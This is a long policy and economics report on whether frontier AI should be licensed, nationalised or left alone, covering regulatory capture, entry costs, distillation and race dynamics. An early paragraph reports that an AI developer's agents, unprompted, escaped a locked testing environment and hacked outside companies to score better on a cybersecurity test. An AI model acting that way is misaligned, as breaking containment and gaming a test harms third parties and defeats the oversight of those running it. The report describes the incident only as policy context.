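# Licensed Oligopoly or Public Ownership of Frontier AI, and the Regulatory Capture Argument

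## The problem and the range of government responses

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and operate computers, among other tasks. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, defines the term to include any general-purpose model that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the threshold rises as models improve. Companies that train models at or near this threshold are called frontier developers. In late 2026, the leaders are three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their competitors include Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. Some developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight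 models, which means they publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify the models.

Governments worried about frontier AI have two far-reaching options. They could set up a licensing regime, which would make it illegal to train or release certain models without official permission and might leave only a few companies in the business. Or they could nationalise AI companies, taking ownership of either the whole company or its key assets. Some critics warn that safety rules under a licensing regime will protect the companies already in the lead, and others that nationalisation would give governments a dangerous tool. Some people oppose both options for these reasons.

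Two disclosures in 2026 brought the matter to the White House. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic revealed in April that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. This raised the fear that people would misuse the model. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, without being asked to, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test.

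### Why developers may buy too little safety

A developer that releases a model early collects the revenue, but if the model then helps somebody break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and externalities lead companies to spend too little on prevention. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra round of testing costs $50 million and lowers the expected damage from a model by $200 million, leaving society $150 million better off. If the developer would pay for only a tenth of any damage, the test saves it just $20 million, so it skips the test. Developers don't pay for all the damage because courts cannot always trace a harm to a model and because no company can pay out more than it owns, which is the more important limit in a catastrophe.

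The argument needs some qualification because developers bear part of the harm from accidents and don't keep all the gains. OpenAI, for example, paused its own model training after the July break-in. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, says competition may pass most of the economic value to the people who use AI. Delaying a release would then deprive outsiders of benefits too, so a safety rule has to prevent more harm than the delay causes.

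Rivalry between developers widens the gap. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) describes a market in which companies expect the maker of the best model to take most of the business, which favours speed over careful safety work. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two developers can each test for three more months or release now. Each does best if it alone releases and worst if it alone tests. Releasing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, so both release, even though both would be better off if both tested.

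People inside the industry describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition stating that no lab could slow down alone. Anthropic had made the same point in June, when it said that a worldwide slowdown would probably be good but that it expected rivals to race ahead if only one company stopped (Philstar, 2026). This belief is also convenient for a company that does not want to stop. The dilemma may also be the wrong model. If developers come to fear a catastrophe more than losing the market, each will gladly wait as long as it can be sure that the others are waiting, so they would need verification more than compulsion.

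### From published plans to public ownership

One of the lighter government responses is to require developers to publish a safety framework, a document that says which dangers they test for and what they will do about them. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. California's is in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The lead sponsors cited the summer's hacking incidents as a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026).

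Under mandatory testing, someone other than the developer judges the model. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such testing in four areas, which Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development. Proposals differ on what happens when a model fails. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan, under which the evaluator cannot block a release, with Anthropic's, under which the government can block or reverse one. A test that a model must pass before release is close to a licence. Both plans are still proposals, and no federal statute requires such tests.

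American AI developers in practice seek government permission to release models, though the law does not require it. An executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them for a time. OpenAI then limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, until officials cleared a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) both call this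 de facto licensing, and the latter complains that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". The administration finished the framework in August, but on 13 October Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) noted that it was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

A legal cap would fix the number of permitted developers, but it exists only as a proposal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes close to proposing one. It suggests that the United States and its allies combine the largest training runs in a single public-private project and direct the most advanced chips there, preferentially at first and perhaps exclusively later. Private developers would face no formal ban, but the number of projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one.

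Governments commonly hold minority stakes in neighbouring industries. Hajdari's *Public ownership of AI?* reports that the US government owns about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, and that Britain launched a £500 million fund in April to invest in British AI companies. By July, the idea had only reached the stage of talks for the leading American developers. Kalash (2026) wrote that month in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5 per cent stake, while Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to have 50 per cent.

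Soft nationalisation is growing state control over companies that remain private, through contracts, security rules, orders or small stakes. A state can control a company's important decisions without owning any shares, and owning a tenth of the company does not guarantee it any influence. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a likely sequence in the United States. The government first demands information through reports and tests, then attaches conditions to training and release, and later draws the companies into classified work and directs some of their computing capacity. Parts of this sequence are already in place. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July 2026 the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. China uses similar controls,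 including model registration and the allocation of computing power, so it has little need to seize its AI companies.

Full public ownership exists away from the frontier. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore run public AI labs. Swiss researchers built a public model, Apertus, on state supercomputers, though Schneier concedes in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* that it does not seriously compete with the latest private models. Nationalising a leading American developer remains a proposal.

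### How many, who owns, who checks

The number of frontier developers, who owns them, and who checks their work can each change without the other two changing, but arguments about these measures often merge the three. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, discusses state ownership, licensing rules, and regulated monopoly as if adopting one meant adopting the others.

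The number of AI developers can fall without any change in ownership or oversight. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) trace concentration in the AI industry to the structure of the technology, and training costs alone can drive companies out of the market.

Ownership can also change on its own. If the US government bought half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, they would still be two companies, and nobody new would be testing their models. Public ownership can even add a competitor. Schneier supports an "AI Public Option", a government-built model that private models would have to match or beat to win business.

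Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares proposals from the heads of the three leading developers for who should do the checking. Amodei wants a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision, modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. None of these plans sets the number of developers or changes who owns them.

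The answers influence one another in practice. France had roughly 200 electricity generating companies and 1,150 distributors before the state took over the industry in the 1940s and created one large company, Électricité de France. Kalash warns that a government that owns part of an AI company may become reluctant to investigate it.

### Oligopoly by design and by side effect

An oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers. It is government-mandated when the law restricts the market to a few permitted firms, whether or not lawmakers intended that result. The law can do this through an explicit cap or through conditions that few firms can meet. Once a cap is reached, it keeps out a new company even if that company satisfies every safety requirement in the statute, while costly rules let the company in if it can raise the money to comply. Only a change in the law can lift a cap, but a government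 can soften costly rules by scaling them to a model's capability or by supplying free compliance tools. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) recommends both measures.

The unpublished White House framework may be the early stage of an accidental oligopoly. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials previewed it to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its release, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest labs. However, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the plan would spare cheaper open models from review. Small developers whose models are exempt would lose little by not seeing the rules.

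Critics of such rules tend to use "regulatory capture" and "entrenchment" interchangeably. Regulatory capture occurs when the regulated industry or another special interest steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Entrenchment occurs when a rule protects established firms, or incumbents, from new competitors, whether or not anyone intended it.

Regulatory capture and the entrenchment of large companies can occur separately or together. A regulator acting in good faith can entrench three companies by requiring a test that only they can afford. Capture can also occur without entrenchment. If all developers lobbied together until a legislature dropped its testing requirement, the public would lose protection, but newcomers would be no worse off. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, describes a similar case in finance, where banks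 paid the private agencies that rated their securities and many risky securities got top ratings. The payments corrupted the ratings without keeping new banks out of the market. Both problems occurred at the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airline routes and prices until the late 1970s. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter had appointed to the board, found it so thoroughly captured that he helped to abolish it. Whether a company lobbied for a rule and whether that rule shuts out rivals therefore require separate evidence.

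### Licensing, public ownership or neither

The case for licensing starts from competition between developers, because one that tests for longer loses ground to one that does not. A rule that binds all of them from the same day removes that penalty. A duty to publish test results does not, since a company may publish an alarming result and release the model anyway. The burden on everyone else could be small, because the rule would cover only a handful of the most powerful models and the gains from AI come mainly from its use. The summer of 2026 added the argument that a government frightened by a model will intervene whether or not a statute sets out how, so the choice is between a licence with published conditions and one with secret conditions. The Center for American Progress deeply distrusts the present administration, yet it wants Congress to give presidents a clear, temporary power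 to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

Advocates of public ownership reply that a licence restrains the profit motive but does not remove it. Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that the founders of both companies feared what unrestrained corporations would do with AI, yet both companies became such corporations. They would turn the research side into national laboratories under Congress and run the computing side like a water or electricity utility. A public owner could also stop paying for rival training runs that duplicate one another. Their plan applies only if investors abandon the companies, which they think possible because models lose their value within months and free competitors are close behind. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, would not wait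 for that, because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction, which few people would leave with private shareholders. Developers have given this argument some support, since a company that withholds a model because it is too dangerous to sell concedes that it is not an ordinary product.

People who oppose both licensing and public ownership fear concentrated control over AI more than the technology itself. Whoever licenses or owns a model can also influence what it tells people and do favours for friends. The R Street Institute cites the special stake in U.S. Steel that the Trump administration used to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant, and asks what similar pressure would do to a company whose product is information. These critics also argue that markets discover things planners miss, and point out that some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago.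 Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, extends the suspicion to the labs, which he thinks have begun to see themselves as governors of the technology. Critics can hold this position and still accept that AI can harm third parties. R Street accepts broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone, and Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, would hold off on heavy regulation for now while building up the government's ability to act later.

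## What it costs to enter frontier AI and how long a lead lasts

A safety rule can entrench the leading developers only if they would otherwise face new rivals. A licence would have little effect on the number of competitors if training costs alone will reduce the market to one or two companies, but a large effect if it keeps out newcomers who would otherwise catch up within months. Economists and lawyers disagree about which case describes frontier AI.

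### Natural monopoly, and how much it matters

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more. Formally, C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2), where C is the cost of making a given quantity, and Q1 and Q2 are the quantities two separate firms would make. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a factory big enough to make every ping-pong ball the world wants. A second factory would add to the cost, and nobody would need its output.

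AI models have a similar cost structure. Let F be the cost of training a model and c the computing cost of answering one query, so that training a model and answering Q queries costs C(Q) = F + cQ. One company that serves everybody pays F + c(Q1 + Q2). Two companies that each train their own model pay 2F + c(Q1 + Q2), which is F more. The condition therefore holds whenever training costs something and the cost per query is constant. Narechania made this argument in 2022, and *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, by Sitaraman and Narechania, repeats that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly "even under narrow definitions".

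Goldstein and Salib reply that the fixed cost F matters only relative to the size of the market. Their figures, which date from 2023 to 2025 and are partly speculative, are about $1 billion to train GPT-5, about $5 billion to answer users' queries, and more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. A single supplier would therefore spend $6 billion and two suppliers $7 billion, or 17 per cent more. If the two split the customers evenly, each would take in $6.5 billion and spend $3.5 billion, and revenue could fall by almost half before either lost money. One supplier would still be cheaper than two, so AI meets the cost condition and the title of their essay goes too far. But the duplicated training is cheap enough for the market to support a second developer.

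They also point out that the condition can fail once the first factory is full, because a rival may then be able to build the next one as cheaply as the owner could. Anthropic has reached something like this limit. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, citing the company's stock-market filing, that computing capacity bought on short-term contracts costs it significantly more than capacity under multi-year deals. But a rival would be bidding for the same scarce chips, so dividing the queries between two companies would not make answering them cheaper.

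A price war usually drives the second firm out of a natural monopoly. If two models are interchangeable, each owner gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches marginal cost c, and then neither earns back its fixed cost F. Developers can avoid this if their products differ or if one of them stays ahead long enough to recover its costs. Goldstein and Salib think the products differ, since some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's and some pay for both.

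The balance between F and c is also shifting. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the running cost, excluding training, of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. If c fell thirteenfold in the example above and the number of queries stayed the same, query costs would drop from $5 billion to about $0.4 billion, and a second developer would add 72 per cent to the total cost instead of 17 per cent. So far, however, growth in use has put upward pressure on query costs. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026, while prices were falling.

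### When a follower can afford to enter

A newcomer can enter as a fast follower, a developer that matches a leading model some months later at much lower cost. Followers can spend less because researchers keep finding ways to train a model of given ability with less computation. If the required computation falls by a factor of g each year and the price of computation stays the same, then t years after a model is trained at cost F, a model of the same ability will cost F/g^t to train. A follower with a budget of B can enter when F/g^t falls to B, after t = ln(F/B) / ln(g) years.

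Estimates of g vary widely. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put it between 2 and 6, while *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 across several studies. The estimates differ partly because researchers define capability differently. One method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses as a check, sorts models into bands of similar capability, finds the first model in each band, and then looks for later models that reached the same band with less computation.

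Suppose the leader's model cost $1 billion and the follower can raise $100 million. The figures are invented, but the waiting time depends only on their ratio.

| Yearly fall in training computation | Time until the $1 billion model costs $100 million | Cost of matching it after three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 40 months | $841 million |
| 3 times | 25 months | $760 million |
| 6 times | 15 months | $639 million |
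| 60 times | 7 months | $359 million |

Goldstein and Salib's main example falls in the middle of this table. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released V3, a clearly better model, and said it had cost just over $5 million to train. That is a twentyfold fall in 21 months, or about 5.5-fold a year. Critics objected that the $5 million excluded the research behind the cheaper method. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure also excludes research, and that anyone can now copy DeepSeek's published method for about the same money.

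A follower may do worse than one would expect from the averages. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of data. A company that trains on a small budget would benefit less from both.

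Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier training run has multiplied by about 2.4 every year since 2016. A follower that stays L years behind pays the leader's current cost divided by (2.4g)^L, where g is the factor by which the cost of matching a given model falls each year. If g is 3, a follower six months behind pays 37 per cent of what the leader pays, and one a year behind pays 14 per cent. Those percentages would stay the same if both trends continued, but the follower's cost in dollars would also multiply by 2.4 every year. If a frontier run costs $1 billion today, the company six months behind pays about $370 million now and would pay more than $2 billion in two years. Goldstein and Salib expect fast following to continue indefinitely, which may be right, but fewer companies will be able to afford it.

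### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are the best way to measure how long a lead lasts, because anyone can test them and their release dates are public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight models' scores on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

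Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The gaps at earlier releases show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true technical lead could be longer.

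Other measures mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index, up from its earlier estimate of three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. The gap is wider in hacking, the ability that worries governments most. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, more than half a year behind closed models.

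The estimated lag of open models depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by letting the questions leak into its training data, so the private figure is probably closer to what a demanding customer would notice. Estimates also differ on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In the 17-benchmark comparison, it was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek-R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another Artificial Analysis index, shows the gap peaking at nearly ten months in December 2024 and shrinking to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

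The idea that leads in AI do not last predates these numbers. In May 2023, an internal Google memo titled "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" leaked. A moat is a lasting advantage that stops rivals from competing away a firm's profits. The memo's author, a Google engineer, had watched hobbyists adapt a leaked Meta model for a few hundred dollars or less and concluded that free models would soon make closed ones hard to sell. The memo has held up fairly well on the technology, since open models have stayed within months of the best, but its business forecast has done badly so far because customers have spent rapidly growing amounts on the best closed models.

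### Distillation and access to the leader's model

Falling training costs cannot explain a lag as short as three or four months. At a rate of 3 in the table, three months of progress cuts the cost by only a quarter. The leading followers must therefore be spending heavily, working more efficiently than average or learning from the leader's model.

Learning from the leader's model usually means distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. The follower sends a strong model many thousands of questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves computation because the follower's model learns from worked solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. In 2023 Stanford researchers made Alpaca by training a small Meta model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, for under $600. Early copies picked up the stronger model's style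 better than its abilities, but later ones did better. DeepSeek fine-tuned several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that its R1 model had solved, and their scores in mathematics and coding rose sharply.

Leading developers forbid competitors to distill their models, which means training other models on their outputs. They can also close suspicious accounts, limit queries and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is the most useful part for training another model. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Followers rarely disclose how much they depend on distillation, so it is uncertain how far they would fall back without it. They would still have their own researchers and a large published literature.

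Limits on access can lengthen a lead whatever their purpose, since nobody can distil a model they cannot query. Suppose a follower needs three months of access to match a new model. If the leader withholds the model from everyone for an extra month, its technical lead grows by a month, but it still gets only three months of sales without competition. If it sells the model to approved customers during that month, it gets four. The White House arrangements of summer 2026, under which officials influenced which companies got new models first, fit the second case. They may be justified on security grounds and still be worth money to the developers whose models they restrict.

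### Capital, chips and power

Training a frontier model takes a large amount of money up front. Anthropic spent $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to accounts reported by Nolan, and made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. It has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

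These commitments make Goldstein and Salib's comparison of a $1 billion training run with a $13 billion market less reassuring. Some of the committed computing power will train models and some will answer queries. A company that has signed for it must pay whether or not the queries come, so much of the variable cost c becomes fixed cost F. A new rival would have to make similarly large commitments before it had any customers. Companies that have already paid for this much capacity also have good reason to keep cutting prices in a price war, which makes the market less attractive to new entrants.

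Investors have nonetheless been willing to pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. The company started in 2021, so a newcomer raised enough capital to compete at the frontier within five years. But Anthropic had an excellent early record and raised money when investors were unusually keen on AI, so its success is weaker evidence that a company starting in 2027 could do the same.

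Money alone is not enough to get chips. In 2023 Sitaraman and Narechania described a supply chain with very few companies at each step. Nvidia had between 80 and 95 per cent of the market for AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them, and only the Dutch company ASML sold the machines needed to make the smallest chips, at $150 million to $200 million each. The shortage is now in capacity on TSMC's most advanced production lines. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that AI chips took 9 per cent of the output of one such line in 2025 and cite projections of 60 per cent for 2026 and 90 per cent for 2027. Nvidia and the large cloud companies hold contracts for several years ahead, which a new entrant could not match in a reasonable time. Electricity is a similar obstacle, because the grid connection and power supply for a large data centre take years to arrange.

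American export controls deny Chinese developers the best chips, which makes them a natural test of how much the chip barrier matters. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, so Chinese buyers evidently feel the shortage. Even so, a Chinese company makes the best open-weight model. Scarce chips seem to have kept Chinese developers a few months behind without stopping them from competing. The barrier may also get lower. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google designs its own chips and that AMD and Intel are trying to break into Nvidia's market.

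### Data, staff and secret methods

The most familiar way for a technology company to become impossible to displace is through its users. Facebook, for example, is more useful to each member when more people join. Narechania saw a similar feedback loop in AI, in which a popular model collects more data from its users, improves faster and becomes more popular still. If the loop were strong, a small early lead would grow until no competitor could close it.

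Goldstein and Salib think a change in training methods has mostly broken the loop. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them to predict ever larger amounts of human text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The scarce resources are then good problems and virtual environments to practise in, which engineers can build without any users. Too much training on what users like can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering.

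The argument is strongest for mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer, and weaker for practical work. Goldstein and Salib imagine a model that learns an electrician's job by watching through a camera and directing a human, and they concede that data from use could then matter again. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think such data may already matter in coding, because an AI developer can learn from how large numbers of programmers use its tool. They expect the effect to be small elsewhere, since the valuable data is usually on the customer's own servers and business contracts bar the developer from training on it.

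Skilled staff are scarce, and money does not reliably buy a good team. Meta and xAI have had almost unlimited resources, but Garicano and Saa-Requejo note that they still struggle to keep up with the leaders. Staff can also leave and take what they know with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's two main rivals.

So far, companies have not kept new methods to themselves for long. Google published the transformer in 2017, and two start-ups used it to overtake Google. OpenAI did not explain in detail how it trained its first reasoning model, released in September 2024, but about four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper describing its own method.

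Automated research could help a developer turn a lead of a few months into a longer one, if its best model speeds up its research and rivals cannot use that model. In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), the main economic study on the side of concentration, Korinek and Vipra look ahead to AI that can replace human labour, including that of AI researchers. Developers are now planning for this. According to Mowshowitz, the business plan in Anthropic's filing centres on using AI to improve AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures how quickly OpenAI's researchers are adopting coding agents.

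Open-weight models have lagged the frontier by about three to four months on most general measures in 2026, even as the use of AI in research has grown fast. This does not yet indicate a runaway lead. But the measures cover only released models, so a developer that kept its strongest model for internal research could pull ahead for some time before the public figures showed it.

### Distribution and switching costs

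A developer with an existing product can put its model in front of customers who would never look for one. Google can do this through its search engine and phones, and Microsoft through its office software. Sitaraman and Narechania worry about companies that own several layers of the industry. A cloud company with a stake in a model developer could give that developer better terms than the developer's rivals get, and a model developer could favour its own applications over outside applications built on the same model.

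Distribution has mattered less for frontier models than these fears implied. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers, the users and the key invention, and it still lost the lead. Anthropic reached $17 billion in quarterly revenue without owning an office suite or a phone. ChatGPT's audience of more than 900 million weekly users is probably now a larger advantage than owning products like these, at least among casual users who have no reason to look for something better.

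Business customers can switch AI providers more easily. A company's software sends text to a model and gets text back, so according to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, changing providers can be as simple as changing a setting. Switching cloud providers is harder because they charge customers to move their data out and sign them to multi-year contracts. A business that buys its models through a cloud company may therefore be free to change models but still be tied to that cloud company.

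Anthropic's results suggest that customers do switch providers. Its revenue grew by 144 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47 per cent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown largely to several models that users disliked and strong competition from OpenAI, though he also mentions seasonal effects. Anthropic also offered discounts, which locked-in customers would not have needed, and told investors that these and lower prices had cost it about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters.

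### Who keeps the profits

Garicano and Saa-Requejo conclude that frontier developers are in a poor position to keep the value they create, because their customers can leave at any time and their suppliers are near-monopolists. Open-weight models also limit what the developers can charge. In the spring of 2026, the most used Chinese model cost $1.15 per million output tokens, the fragments of text that developers bill for, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. A developer that stopped investing would soon fall behind, so each must put its earnings into the next training run. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare this to EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent all its earnings from the scanner on staying ahead, and needed a rescue by 1980.

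Anthropic's accounts partly support them. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19 to 15 per cent between the second and third quarters, mostly because of expensive short-term computing. It also cut prices over the same period. The operating loss is less informative because it included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. But a 15 per cent margin on $17 billion of revenue is still about $2.5 billion in one quarter, more than a company selling a commodity would be likely to earn.

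The price gap also suggests that models are not close substitutes, since few customers would otherwise pay twenty times more for one of them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think most organisations would gain little from the newest model, because their problem is reorganising work, not a lack of intelligence. They are probably right for many tasks, but Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Developers may therefore be able to charge high prices for what only the newest models can do, then lose that business to cheaper models a few months later.

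Goldstein and Salib regard a market with about four companies at the frontier, and followers a few months behind, as close to ideal. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize for work on innovation. Aghion and Howitt argue that companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need new products and have enough market power to profit from them, and such a market might be near that point. For the same reason, Goldstein and Salib oppose regulating AI companies like water or electricity utilities, even if the industry turns out to be a natural monopoly. The theory broadly supports their argument, but it doesn't show that four is the right number of companies or that four months is the right lead. It also covers only innovation and prices, and a government worried about dangerous models may not want the fastest possible innovation.

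The two sides disagree less about the present than their conclusions suggest. Korinek and Vipra accept that developers have competed fiercely, but worry that economies of scale could later tip the market towards a few companies, and that companies owning several layers of the industry could speed this up. Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look concentrated, and leave both out of their analysis. So far the evidence on models favours Goldstein and Salib, since prices are falling and trailing developers have kept up. The growth of spending commitments and the shortage of chips favour Korinek and Vipra, and both have become more important since most of this literature appeared.

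Even a competitive industry could contain very powerful companies. Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which four developers each take in $10 trillion a year by 2045 and keep only 1 per cent as profit. None would have market power in the economist's sense, but governments would find it very hard to ignore a company that size.

### The market without new regulation

If governments added no new rules, the next year or two would probably look much like 2026. Three to five developers would compete at the frontier, and the lead would keep changing hands. A larger group of Chinese developers and a few big American companies, such as Amazon, would trail them by about three to six months in general ability and by more in hacking. The price of any given ability would keep falling quickly. Chip makers would keep a large share of the industry's profits as long as the chip shortage lasted.

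New companies would seldom reach the frontier in such a market, because they would need tens of billions of dollars and chips that others have already reserved. A company or government with a few hundred million dollars could still realistically enter some way behind the frontier, though the price would rise each year. These prospects would change if automated research made a lead grow by itself, or if the leaders managed to cut followers off from their models.

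Anyone who claims that a rule would entrench the leaders therefore needs to specify which companies it would hold back. A rule that applied only at the frontier would exclude few newcomers, because the cost of computing already excludes most of them. Extending it to the followers could do much more harm to competition, because they force the leaders to cut prices. If compliance delayed the best open-weight models by another three months, the lead that Raschka measured in December would roughly double, and so would the time in which the leaders could charge frontier prices.

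## Whether fewer developers would be safer

Rules that hold followers back would raise prices, but a government might accept higher prices if a market with fewer developers were safer. The number of developers matters whoever owns them, since two public laboratories can race each other as hard as two companies can. With fewer developers, each faces fewer rivals, and a regulator can watch each one more closely. But fewer outsiders can spot a developer's mistakes, and customers have fewer alternatives if it fails.

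The answer also depends on which developers one counts. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, but still describes the market as highly oligopolistic. Most of the 47 are well behind the leaders. The safety argument is mainly about whether the three to five companies at the frontier should become one or two.

### A race with more or fewer teams

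A two-player prisoner's dilemma cannot show the effect of adding more players. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

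A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The extra danger harms the team only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, so the expected harm is ε/n. Setting the two equal gives s = μ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the danger of its own AI.

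The formulas give these risks when e = 1 and μ = 2:

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a small lead means few precautions. Frontier developers today can read one another's benchmark scores, so their situation is closest to the bottom row, where adding another team always increases the risk.

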